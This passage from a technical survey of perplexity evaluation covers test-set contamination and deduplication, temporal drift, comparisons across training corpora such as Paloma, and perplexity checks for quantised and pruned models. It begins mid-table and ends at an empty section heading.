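| Corpus | Validation examples with a near copy in the training set | Validation tokens in an exact copy of 50 or more tokens |
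|---|---|---|
| C4 | 4.60% | 1.38% |
| RealNews (news pages) | 14.35% | 3.37% |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | 4.92% | 0.019% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.72% | 0.67% |

The exact method finds almost nothing in the One Billion Word Benchmark because 90% of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens.

C4 has these near copies even though Google removed repeated lines when building it. Much of the repeated text comes from software that fills in a template. For example, two pages advertising flights differ only in details such as dates, airports and the number of flights a week. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurs 61,036 times in the training set and 61 times in the validation set.

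To measure the effect on perplexity, Lee and colleagues scored the near copies separately for models that other teams had already released.

| Model and corpus | Whole validation set | Near copies | No near copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, One Billion Word Benchmark | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
| GROVER-Base, RealNews | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL, RealNews | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

Text that is copied often may also be easier to predict, which could explain these differences. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained models of the same design on the original C4 and two versions without the repeated text. On validation pages with near copies in the original training set, the models trained on the cleaned versions had clearly higher perplexity. On pages without near copies, all the models scored about the same. Training on the copies had therefore lowered perplexity on the matching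 pages.

The effect on the overall C4 score was small in this experiment, but *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that small models trained on many passes over 100 million tokens of C4 had a higher loss on the ordinary C4 validation set when the training data was deduplicated. A developer who removes duplicates can therefore get a worse C4 score without having a worse model. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, models trained on C4 without near copies had the lowest perplexity on the One Billion Word Benchmark and Wiki-40B.

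### Overlap with WikiText-103

Leaked text was a particular concern for Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind because their model, RETRO, looks up similar passages in a database of training text while it predicts, so it can copy a leaked article without having memorised it. They removed the WikiText-103 validation and test articles from their Wikipedia data. They also removed any training document with a similarity of 0.8 or more to a test document, based on runs of 13 tokens.

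This method still missed some copies, probably because it compares whole documents. If a web page is a 300-word excerpt from a 4,000-word article, every run of 13 words on the page is also in the article, but the similarity between the two is only about 0.07.

The team then measured the remaining overlap in smaller pieces, with a method that works for any language model:

1. Cut the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens.
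2. For each chunk, find the ten most similar passages in the training data.
3. Find the longest run of tokens that the chunk shares with any of those passages.
4. Divide its length by the length of the chunk. This gives the overlap, r, which is 0 for no shared tokens and 1 for a complete copy.
5. Choose a maximum overlap, α, and compute bits per byte on only the chunks at or below it.

bpb(α) = loss in bits on chunks with r ≤ α ÷ bytes in those chunks

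An α of 1 gives the ordinary score, while 0.125 keeps only chunks that share no more than about eight tokens in a row with the retrieved passages. On both C4 and WikiText-103, including chunks with more overlap lowered the loss for both ordinary transformers and RETRO, but more so for RETRO.

The table compares the largest RETRO model, with 7.5 billion weights, to a transformer of about the same size without retrieval. The last column is calculated from the other two.

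| Test text | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 validation set (perplexity) | 10.65 | 2.22 | 66% |
| C4 (bits per byte) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 15% |
| Wikipedia articles from September 2021 (bits per byte) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 6% |

The September 2021 articles were added or heavily edited after the team collected its training data, and the team excluded new articles that strongly overlapped with older text. Retrieval reduced the loss on the September 2021 articles by only 6%, so most of the 66% reduction on WikiText-103 probably came from copying leaked text. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that leakage explained only a modest fraction of RETRO's gains overall. That is plausible for the new articles, but hard to reconcile with a perplexity of 2.22 on WikiText-103.

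Part of their evidence was that retrieval still helped on chunks with an overlap of 0.125 or less. But copying can start after a shorter match. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) measured a RETRO model's loss token by token. At an overlap of five tokens, the loss was only 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap.

A model without retrieval can benefit from leaked test text only by memorising it. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) tested this by training models with and without 82 books that contain sentences from LibriSpeech, a speech recognition benchmark made from audiobooks. Perplexity on the leaked sentences fell most for the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights. Adding more training text did not noticeably reduce the effect. The contaminated models also gave lower probabilities to sentences that had not leaked, so contamination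 may improve a benchmark score while making predictions on new text slightly worse.

### How Paloma removes test text

Magnusson and colleagues ask researchers to remove Paloma's test text from the training data before training models for a comparison on Paloma. Their procedure compares paragraphs, so it catches a test excerpt inside an otherwise unrelated document.

1. A program records every test paragraph in a Bloom filter. This is a long row of bits, all 0 at first. Several hash functions convert each paragraph into positions in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1.
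2. The program converts each training paragraph in the same way. If any of its bits is 0, the paragraph is definitely not in the test text. If all of them are 1, it almost certainly is, although unrelated paragraphs can occasionally match by chance.
3. The program ignores paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens, such as "All rights reserved", because they often match by coincidence. It also ignores paragraphs that contain only punctuation, spaces and emoji.
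4. If any paragraph matches, the program removes the entire training document. Removing only the paragraph would leave a gap in the text.

Code is exempt because it consists mostly of short lines that many programs share. Paloma's scores on code may therefore include leaked text.

The Bloom filter needs a fixed number of steps per paragraph, so it is practical for trillions of tokens. The procedure removed 0.010% of documents from C4, 0.062% from Dolma (Ai2's training corpus) and 2.753% from The Pile, which contains some of its sources more than once by design.

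Removing whole documents is most likely to discard long texts that are often quoted, because these are the most likely to contain a match. Magnusson and colleagues give the example of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. They consider this loss acceptable for controlled research but advise caution for models that people will use.

### Edited copies, paraphrases and translations

Paloma's filter only catches exact matches, so it misses a copied paragraph if even one character is different. Google had already removed repeated lines from C4, so most of the remaining copies were near copies like the flight advertisements. The small share of documents the filter removed from C4 is therefore weak evidence that little test text had leaked.

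A search for exact matches can also miss a copy because of formatting. Nearly every paragraph of WikiText-103 has spaces before its commas and full stops, so it cannot exactly match the same paragraph on an ordinary web page unless the researcher detokenises it first. The unknown-word marker can also prevent a match, as in the Radcliffe article, where it replaces the last word of the film title "Kill Your Darlings".

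MinHash tolerates a few changes, but not many. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the probability of flagging a pair of documents with similarity s is:

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability of flagging a pair with a similarity of 0.8 is more than 99%. If an editor changes every twentieth token of a text, each change breaks five five-token runs. The similarity between the original and the edited copy is then 0.6, and the probability of flagging the pair is less than 2%. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) also notes that there are several valid definitions of a duplicate, so a corpus cleaned by one definition may still contain duplicates by another.

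These methods would normally miss a thorough paraphrase, which shares few runs of words with the original, or a translation, which shares little more than names and numbers. Both should also help a model less than an exact copy would. A French biography of Radcliffe could teach a model which film came first, making the title easier to predict in the English article, but it wouldn't teach the article's exact wording. It is debatable whether this counts as contamination, since knowing facts about the world is part of predicting text well.

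### Checks on recent models

Recent contamination checks often focus on question-answering benchmarks. *FLUX* (2026), for instance, screened about 62 million documents for its training corpus against nine such benchmarks and removed 243. None of the nine was a perplexity benchmark, so a model trained on FLUX could still have a low WikiText-103 perplexity because test articles were in its training data.

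A common check, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, flags a test item if it shares 13 consecutive words with the training data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) still follows this protocol. The check suits short questions, but a WikiText-103 test article has about 4,100 words, and a single quotation could get the whole article flagged. Borgeaud and colleagues checked each chunk of text separately, which lets a researcher leave out the quotation and score the rest.

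Outsiders can run these checks only if the training data is public. For example, *Gaperon* (2025) searched the training text of OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, for questions from the MMLU test.

### Scoring text written after training

Another approach is to test a model on text that did not exist when its training ended. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* scores base models on recent scientific papers, code, news, Wikipedia articles and fan fiction. Its developer gives one to two weeks as an example of the text's age. The score is the size of the text after compression with the model, as a percentage of its original size.

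In late November 2026, Google's gemma-4-31B ranked first with an average of 6.291%, or about 0.50 bits per byte. Its scores ranged from 3.084% on C++ code to 9.130% on fan fiction, with 9.102% on GitHub's Markdown files. Changing the mix of sources could therefore move the average by more than the difference between the leading models.

New text solves the problem only if it is newer than the model's training data, and developers do not always publish the cutoff date for that data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found no published cutoff for DeepSeek-V3-0324. The model's output gave the date as September 2023, while the benchmark's estimate was July 2024. Text published after a model's release avoids this uncertainty. Some researchers instead train models only on text from before a fixed date, as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) does with Polish writing from before 1918. This method cannot be used to find an existing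 model's cutoff.

Even then, new pages can quote or republish old ones, which is why Borgeaud and colleagues checked their September 2021 articles for overlap.

The main drawback is that scores from different months cannot be compared directly, because text from November 2026 may be harder or easier to predict than text from May 2024. To compare a new model with older ones, researchers have to score the older models again on the new text, which is possible only if those models are still available. They also have to keep replacing the test text, because developers may include it in the training data of their next models.

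Scoring every model on the same new text does not make the comparison entirely fair. On Uncheatable Eval, Llama 2 13B, from 2023, scores 7.531%, while an RWKV model of about the same size, dated 31 October 2026, scores 6.603%. The newer model may be better designed and trained, but its training data is also closer in time to the test text.

### How changes in language affect perplexity

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much it matters whether the training text comes from the same period as the test text. They trained two transformers of the same design on equal amounts of text and tested both on the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019. One model's training data ended in September 2017, while the other's included documents from 2018 and 2019 that were not in the test set.

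| Test text | Training data includes 2018–2019 | Training data ends in 2017 | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News from the WMT collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| A larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The older model fell further behind as the test documents got newer. It declined fastest on names and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Making the models larger did not solve the problem.

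Words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", were especially difficult. On the WMT news, the older model had a perplexity of 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. Their perplexity was 695 at the first occurrence in a document but 76 at the second if the first was still within the model's context, because the model could copy it. A test on recent news therefore measures both what a model already knows about recent events and how well it picks up new names from the text.

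The later training data may also have included other reports of the same events. Lazaridou and colleagues removed near copies, but an independent report can still make a test article easier to predict. Some of the measured difference could therefore come from closely related articles that other researchers might call contamination.

The team compared the two models on text from the same month, which cancels out differences in how hard the text is. They did not use changes in one model's perplexity from month to month, because document length also varied and affected the score. A researcher using fresh test text can also control for difficulty by scoring a fixed reference model on every new batch, although that model will become more out of date.

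*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that training collections made from Common Crawl change steadily over time, and that models predict text less well the further it is from the period of their training data, whether earlier or later. The loss of accuracy was greater for later text. A model trained on recent web pages may therefore be at a slight disadvantage on C4, which dates from April 2019, but a smaller one than a 2019 model would have on today's web.

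Because of this drift, higher perplexity on text from after a model's cutoff does not prove that the model memorised the earlier text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* compares models' scores on text from before and after their cutoffs, covering 83 months. The gap can reflect memorisation, new names and topics, or harder text.

Question benchmarks have the same ambiguity. All nine models in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) scored 6 to 24 percentage points lower on puzzles posted after the cutoff than on those from 2020 or earlier, but the newer puzzles may have been harder. The absence of a drop doesn't rule out contamination either. In *Test of Time* (2025), a previously reported drop disappeared after a language model reworded the questions, even though the solutions were unchanged.

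## Testing on several standard corpora and on a model's own held-out data

After removing leaked test text, a developer can test the model on a set-aside part of the training collection or on standard corpora from elsewhere. The results can differ because the first test measures how well the model predicts text like its training data, while the second measures how well it predicts text from other sources.

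Loss on a model's own held-out data shows whether training is working and how much a bigger model would help. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes on WebText2, an extended version of GPT-2's training data, and set aside 660 million of its 22.9 billion tokens for testing. Loss on those tokens fell by about 5% each time the number of weights doubled, as long as the models had enough training text. A developer can use such a trend to predict a large model's loss from a few small models before paying to train the large one.

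Loss on fixed outside corpora shows how well models trained on different data predict the same text. Their losses on their own held-out data aren't comparable, because each model is tested on different text.

### Two models, each better on its own data

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same design on different datasets. The table compares the losses of two of these models, one trained on C4 and the other on a version of The Pile without copyrighted text. Each has 417 million weights and was trained on about 8 billion tokens.

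| Test text | Model trained on C4 | Model trained on The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| The Pile | 4.05 | 2.75 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.29 | 3.32 |
| RefinedWeb (web pages) | 3.82 | 3.77 |
| SlimPajama (web pages, code, books and papers) | 3.57 | 3.49 |

The Pile model has a loss of 2.75 on its own held-out data, and the C4 model has 3.17 on its own. The Pile contains computer code, which is often easier to predict than prose, so the lower loss does not mean that The Pile is the better training collection.

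Testing both models on C4 removes that problem but favors the model trained on C4, which wins by 0.54 nats (a perplexity of 24 compared with 41). On The Pile, the other model wins by 1.30 nats (16 compared with 57). Each model has an advantage on text selected and filtered in the same way as its training data.

The two models differ by at most 0.08 on the three corpora that neither trained on. The C4 model is slightly better on FineWeb-Edu, and the Pile model is slightly better on the other two. Most of the large differences in the first two rows therefore come from how closely the test text matches each model's training text.

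### The sources and controls of Paloma

Paloma, a benchmark from Ai2, extends this kind of comparison to 546 domains from 16 sources. Magnusson and colleagues chose the sources for four purposes.

| Purpose | Sources | Domains | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard corpora | C4, English mC4, WikiText-103, Penn Treebank, RedPajama, RefinedWeb, Dolma | 18 | 14.1 |
| Finely divided corpora | Academic papers by field, Wikipedia by topic, large websites in C4, 100 subreddits, 100 programming languages | 515 | 102.1 |
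| Dialects | Tweets in African American and White-aligned English | 2 | 1.4 |
| Fringe communities | Gab, 4chan and a collection of masculinist forums | 11 | 6.0 |

C4, WikiText-103 and Penn Treebank are one domain each and together supply only 2.2% of the tokens. Penn Treebank is in its preprocessed form, with the unknown-word marker. RedPajama is a public reproduction of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model, with separate domains for arXiv papers and other sources.

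Besides removing test text from the training data, Paloma has four controls. The first is that models trained on the same corpus should see it in the same order, because the text a model has seen most recently can affect its predictions. Developers usually join documents into long training sequences, so a researcher has to fix the tokeniser, the sequence length and the random seed as well as the document order.

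The second control is to sample each domain separately, because a random sample of a large corpus may contain hardly any text from its smaller domains. Paloma's target is 100,000 tokens per domain for validation and the same for testing. To choose sample sizes, Magnusson and colleagues scored a public model, Pythia 1.4B, on 20 random samples of C4 at each of several sizes and measured how much the perplexity varied. They assumed that other domains would behave like C4 and acknowledged that this was a simplification.

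The other controls are a shared vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and separate scoring of each document. The team found preliminary signs that joining documents makes the variation between samples harder to predict.

### Six models that differ only in their training data

Magnusson and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion weights on about 150 billion tokens each. They trained three only on Common Crawl pages (C4, English mC4 or RefinedWeb) and the others on The Pile, RedPajama or Dolma, which also contain sources such as books, code and academic papers. The three Common Crawl models had the highest overall perplexities on the benchmark, excluding code and text from fringe communities.

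The largest failure was the C4 model's perplexity of 391,171 on RedPajama's arXiv papers, where guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would have given about 50,000. Yet the same model had a perplexity of 14 on the academic papers in Dolma.

The likely explanation is formatting. RedPajama's papers contain a lot of LaTeX code, which uses curly brackets, and C4 excludes every page that has a curly bracket. The model had learned to give such symbols almost no probability. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well the model predicts scientific prose, and a researcher who saw only the name "arXiv" could easily misread it.

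The other two Common Crawl models failed instead on files in Max, a programming language for music, where the RefinedWeb model had a perplexity of 21,652 and the mC4 model 1,409. A low perplexity on C4 would not have revealed any of these failures.

As training continued from about 20 billion to 150 billion tokens, the C4 model's loss rose on 65 domains and the mC4 model's on 43. The other four models had only six such cases in total. One possible reason is that, with more training, a model assigns lower probability to the kinds of text that filters removed from its training data. For mC4, the team suggests that filters blocked words common in discussions of dating and sexuality. The RefinedWeb model did not deteriorate in this way, so training only on Common Crawl does not always have this effect.

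The gaps between the three models with more varied training data were more predictable and stayed stable through most of training. This suggests that short training runs could be enough to compare such collections. However, the evidence comes from only one run per collection, and the RedPajama model's scores often jumped at the final checkpoint, shortly after a small spike in its training loss.

### Averaging over domains

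Magnusson and colleagues summarise each model's 546 scores with ordinary perplexity, computed from the average loss over all tokens, and a macro average, which is the mean of the domains' separate perplexities.

The arXiv result shows how much the macro average can differ from ordinary perplexity. RedPajama has seven domains of about the same size. If the C4 model had a perplexity of 15 on each of the other six, its macro average would be about 55,900, almost all of it from arXiv. Its ordinary perplexity would be only 64, because that is computed from the average loss, and the loss is 12.9 on arXiv and 2.7 on the others.

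The macro average helps detect a failure on a single domain, but such a failure also makes it a poor guide to typical performance. Ordinary perplexity is more stable, but it depends on how much text each domain contributes. Academic papers supply about a third of the tokens in Paloma's overall score, and the main C4 sample supplies about 2%. Most training collections consist largely of web pages, and a developer who mainly cares about web text might prefer different weights.

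Neither average corrects for some domains being harder to predict than others. Magnusson and colleagues found that perplexity on the three fringe sources was closely related to document length. It was high on Gab's short posts and lower on 4chan's long threads, which give a model more context. The lower perplexity on 4chan is therefore not good evidence that models have learned more from it than from Gab.

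### A few common tokens supply half the loss

The average loss within a single domain also obscures large differences between tokens. Magnusson and colleagues summed the loss for each vocabulary entry and found that 5% of entries accounted for roughly half the total. Common tokens are easier to predict on average, but they occur so often that their losses add up. For example, a word that makes up 5% of a text and has an average loss of 1 adds 0.05 to the overall loss per token, while a name that occurs once in 100,000 tokens with a loss of 10 adds 0.0001.

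A model with lower perplexity can be worse at predicting many individual words. The team compared two Pythia models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The larger one had lower perplexity on every domain, but the smaller one better predicted 8.5% of the vocabulary entries on websites from C4 and 32.1% on the tweets. Most of these entries were rare, but in a collection of international English the smaller model also better predicted the word "I", which occurred 14,703 times.

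### The case for a single test set

Kaplan and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that one held-out set can be enough. They trained models on WebText2 and tested them on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl as well as WebText2. As the models grew, loss fell on all of these texts, and the gap between WebText2 and the others stayed nearly constant.

If the gap between a model's loss on outside text and its loss on its own held-out data were the same for every model, outside tests would not change how the models rank. Suppose two models have losses of 3.0 and 2.8 on their own held-out data, and both losses are 0.3 higher on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia losses are then 3.3 and 3.1, so the order stays the same, and each model's perplexity is 35% higher on Wikipedia than on its own data.

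Kaplan and colleagues also compared fully trained smaller models with a large model partway through training. When the models had the same loss on WebText2, they had about the same loss on the outside texts. The number of layers did not affect this relationship.

These results are compatible with Paloma's because Kaplan's models all learned from the same collection, while Paloma's six learned from different ones. Kaplan's outside texts were also mostly ordinary English writing. Paloma's results for the Pythia models, which share training data too, partly agree with Kaplan's. Larger models had lower loss on every domain, including code, but loss fell about twice as fast on some domains as on others.

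### Predicting one loss from another

Later research replaced the constant gap with a more flexible curve. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six collections, ranging from web pages to pure code. They related a model's loss on its own data to its loss on outside text as follows:

outside loss ≈ K × (own loss − E)^κ + F

E is the lowest loss a model could reach on its own kind of data with unlimited size and training. F is the loss it would still have on the outside text at that point. K and κ are fitted to the measurements. If both are 1, the two losses fall in parallel, as Kaplan's did.

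For most pairs of collections, κ was close to 1, so the curve was nearly straight. The clearest exceptions were pairs where a model trained on English with little or no code was tested on code. There κ was well above 1, so further improvement in English helped less and less with code. For example, if K is 1, κ is 1.5, E is 2 and F is 3, lowering the model's own loss from 3 to 2.5 lowers its loss on code from 4 to 3.35. Lowering its own loss from 2.5 to the minimum of 2 lowers its loss on code only from 3.35 to 3.

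F includes the entropy of the outside text and the extra loss from training on a different source. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this extra loss could be large even when the two mixtures of text looked similar. More training on the same collection cannot remove it, so a developer who wants a low loss on code has to include code in the training data.

The team also found a similar curve between the losses of two models, each measured on its own data, when the models had the same size and amount of training. Using this curve and 88 models trained on one collection, the researchers needed only eight small models trained on a new collection to estimate how loss there would depend on size and training. These estimates explained about 99% of the variation in loss, while estimates from the eight new models alone explained between 45% and 97.5%.

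Mayilvahanan and colleagues then asked what determines the curve relating own loss to outside loss. They compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models, varying the training data, tokeniser, architecture, size, context length and optimiser settings. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. The other changes had little or no effect, even replacing a transformer with Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

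A researcher who keeps the training data fixed and compares two learning rates or model sizes can mostly rely on one held-out set. Someone comparing two training collections needs outside corpora, preferably ones that neither collection closely resembles.

The rule is only approximate, even when the training data is fixed. A Llama transformer and a Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on their own held-out data. On The Pile, the transformer had a loss of 3.89 and Mamba 4.02, a difference of about 14% in perplexity. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the effect of architecture as limited. This is fair compared with the effect of data, but 14% would be a large improvement on most perplexity benchmarks.

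### When an architecture does better only on its own data

A larger exception comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token, so they can have a huge number of weights without needing much more computation. Artetxe and colleagues trained such models and ordinary, "dense" ones on the same six English datasets, then tested both kinds on held-out text from those datasets and on the 22 parts of The Pile. The table compares the perplexities of two models.

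| Test text | Dense, 13 billion weights | Mixture of experts, 207 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Own held-out data | 8.97 | 8.76 |
| Wikipedia | 8.56 | 8.60 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 8.79 | 9.03 |
| arXiv papers | 6.86 | 7.72 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 11.48 | 12.85 |
| Average of all 22 parts of The Pile | 9.39 | 10.28 |

The mixture-of-experts model did better on the held-out data but worse on every part of The Pile. The gap was smallest on Wikipedia, which was also in the training data, and larger on unfamiliar text such as chat logs.

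The dense model took about seven times as much computation to train, so the mixture-of-experts model was still efficient. But its advantage depended on the test data. On their own held-out data, mixture-of-experts models matched dense models trained with 8 to 16 times as much computation. On The Pile, they matched dense models trained with only two to four times as much. A developer who tested only on the models' own held-out data would have greatly overestimated the saving on other text.

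Artetxe and colleagues could not explain why the advantage varied so much. Memorisation may contribute, because a model with more weights can store more near copies of the held-out text. The result also shows that the rule from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who did not test this architecture, does not hold for every design.

### When C4 loss rises and other losses fall

The opposite can also happen. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite C4 pages in other styles, such as that of a Wikipedia article or a question-and-answer list. They then trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text.

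Compared with training on C4 alone, this raised perplexity on the C4 validation set by less than one point. On 21 parts of The Pile, average perplexity fell by about half, and on arXiv papers and Hacker News discussions it fell to just over a third. The paper's abstract claims only an average reduction of more than 10% for the same amount of training computation. A few very poor scores from the C4 model could account for some of the larger reduction, as they do in Paloma's macro average.

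By either figure, a developer who looked only at C4 loss would have rejected a method that improved prediction almost everywhere else. Maini and colleagues argue that comparing the models on C4 is unfair, because a model trained only on C4 is optimised for that text. The mixed model has to divide its capacity between C4 and the rewritten styles.

The original pages were still necessary. A model trained only on rewritten text did much worse on many parts of The Pile, probably because the rewriting removed the odd symbols and formatting of real documents. In a smaller experiment, no single rewriting style was best for every part of The Pile, and choosing the best one for each part would have lowered perplexity by 16%.

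### Distillation helps more on outside text

In distillation, a model learns partly by imitating the probabilities of another model, its teacher. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained student models with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, using 24 teachers. They measured perplexity on held-out FineWeb-Edu and on 11 other corpora, including WikiText-103, C4, news, court judgments, arXiv papers and code.

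The table shows how much some of the teachers improved a student's perplexity compared with ordinary training. Both figures in a row come from the same student.

| Teacher's weights | Teacher's training tokens | Improvement on FineWeb-Edu | Average improvement on 11 outside corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 50 billion | −0.3% | 1.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 3.3% | 7.6% |
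| 8.0 billion | 100 billion | 4.2% | 8.9% |

Distillation from the smallest of these teachers seems to hurt the student slightly on its own held-out data but help it on other text. Lu and Liu averaged the percentage changes for the 11 corpora instead of the perplexities, so one very difficult corpus could not dominate the result. However, they used the test scores to choose how much weight to give the teacher, which probably makes all the improvements look somewhat larger.

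The parallel trend that Kaplan and colleagues found can be tested on the teachers themselves, since all 24 had ordinary training on FineWeb-Edu. Increasing the training text from 100 billion to 300 billion tokens lowered the perplexity of the teacher with 1.7 billion weights by 9% on FineWeb-Edu and 8% on the outside corpora. The same increase lowered the perplexity of the teacher with 8.0 billion weights by 16% on FineWeb-Edu but only 5% on the outside corpora. A falling loss on the training collection can therefore overstate how much a large model is improving on other text.

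### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to *Aster* (2026), a program has to reach a loss below 3.28 on the FineWeb validation set, a perplexity of about 26.6, using eight Nvidia H100 processors. The training text also comes from FineWeb, so the contest measures loss on held-out text from the same source as the training data.

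| Date | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Early 2026 | 95.2 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |

The starting point was a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduced the smallest GPT-2. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists many of the later changes, including a new optimiser, extra connections between layers and faster, less precise arithmetic. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes how the team set the May 2026 record by adding adjustable gates to the attention layers, which allowed them to cut 30 training steps.

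Only some new records reflect an innovation in language modelling, though *Progress over Points* (2025) argues that a new record strongly implies one. The 95.2-second record in *Aster* came from handling the processors' memory better and avoiding repeated calculations. These changes speed up training on any text but have little to do with how a model learns.

Changes to the model or optimiser are more likely to suit one kind of text. In the speedrun, a change that helped with English web pages but hurt with code would count as progress, because contestants don't have to test on code. But they all use the same training collection, and the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that one held-out set is usually adequate in that case. At least one speedrun invention, the Muon optimiser, has also proved useful elsewhere. The Chinese company Moonshot used it to train its much larger Kimi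 K2 model.

Repeated testing is another concern. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. With so many attempts, some of that 2% improvement could come from lucky runs or from settings that happen to suit the validation text.

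The size of the validation set limits the second risk. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) gives its AI agents contest rules under which the loss is averaged over exactly 10,485,760 tokens and the agents may not change the training or validation text. This validation set is more than a hundred times as large as the Penn Treebank test set, so it is harder to fit by chance. But all of its text comes from FineWeb, so its size doesn't show whether an improvement carries over to other text. Scoring each record-breaking model on WikiText-103 and some code would test this with little compute.

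### How recent open projects choose their test text

Other contests have followed the same format. OpenAI's Parameter Golf, which ran from March to April 2026, gave entrants ten minutes on eight H100 processors to train a model that fits in 16 megabytes. According to the contest's page on Mintlify, a documentation site, the only score was bits per byte on the FineWeb validation set. Scoring per byte let entrants design their own tokenisers, which matters when the model has to be so small.

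A new record in Parameter Golf had to improve the loss by at least 0.005 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss of their models varied by about 0.02 between random starting points. If the variation in Parameter Golf was similar, entrants would need several runs to show a real improvement.

The Mintlify documentation for nanochat, a small open project for training chat models, recommends watching bits per byte on validation text during training and then checking CORE, a combined score on a set of language tasks.

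Studies that change the training data or training method tend to test on a wider range of text. Lu and Liu used 11 outside corpora, including WikiText-103 and C4, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues used validation text from five collections, including C4. The older benchmarks are useful here for comparison with other studies, but code needs a separate test.

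## Judging compressed models and new architectures by perplexity

Many researchers who use WikiText-2 and C4 today take a released language model rather than training their own, make it smaller or faster, and check that it still predicts text about as well as before. Perplexity suits this job because it takes little compute and nobody has to write questions or mark answers. The WikiText-2 test set fills only about 150 windows of 2,048 tokens.

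Comparing a compressed model with its original also involves fewer confounding factors than comparing two developers' models. Both versions learned from the same data and use the same tokeniser, so any difference in perplexity comes from the compression. *POP* (2026), a paper on pruning, treats a low perplexity as a sign that the compressed model's probabilities have stayed close to the original's. Leaked test text also matters less because both models have seen it, although compression may reduce the ability to predict a memorised article more than the ability to predict a new one.

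### Quantisation and pruning

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit weight can take only 16. Suppose the weights in one row of a layer run from −0.3 to 0.3. With 16 evenly spaced levels, the steps are 0.04 apart, and a weight of 0.13 is rounded to 0.14. If the same row also contains a single weight of 3.0, the steps widen to 0.22 and nearly all the other weights are rounded to one of three or four levels.

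Simple rounding treats every weight separately. The method in *GPTQ* rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to offset the error. These adjustments are meant to keep each layer's output on a sample of text, called the calibration text, close to the original. At 3 bits per weight, OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, takes about 63 gigabytes and fits on one graphics processor instead of five.

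Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. The simplest version removes the smallest weights. Two widely used methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, also use calibration text to choose which weights to remove.

### The usual test

The 2022 GPTQ paper reports perplexity per token on each test corpus, with the text joined together and split into separate 2,048-token windows. It also reports accuracy on LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage. The table shows the results for OPT-175B.

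| Version | WikiText-2 | Penn Treebank | C4 | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 8.34 | 12.01 | 10.13 | 75.6% |
| Simple rounding, 4 bits | 10.54 | 14.22 | 11.61 | 71.3% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 8.37 | 12.26 | 10.28 | 76.8% |
| Simple rounding, 3 bits | 7,300 | 8,000 | 4,600 | 0% |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 8.68 | 12.68 | 10.67 | 76.2% |

A broken model is very easy to detect by its perplexity. Simple rounding to 3 bits breaks this model, and rounding to 4 bits gives it a worse perplexity on WikiText-2 than the 10.13 of an uncompressed OPT model with 13 billion weights.

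The test has changed little since. *CoCurve* (2026) reports perplexity on the same three corpora for six models with 10% to 50% of their weights pruned. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) uses WikiText-2 with 2,048-token windows to study the effect of quantising activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Rounding the activations of Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits raised its perplexity from 7.81 to 8.36 at the best setting.

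### Calibration text, scripts and the unknown-word marker

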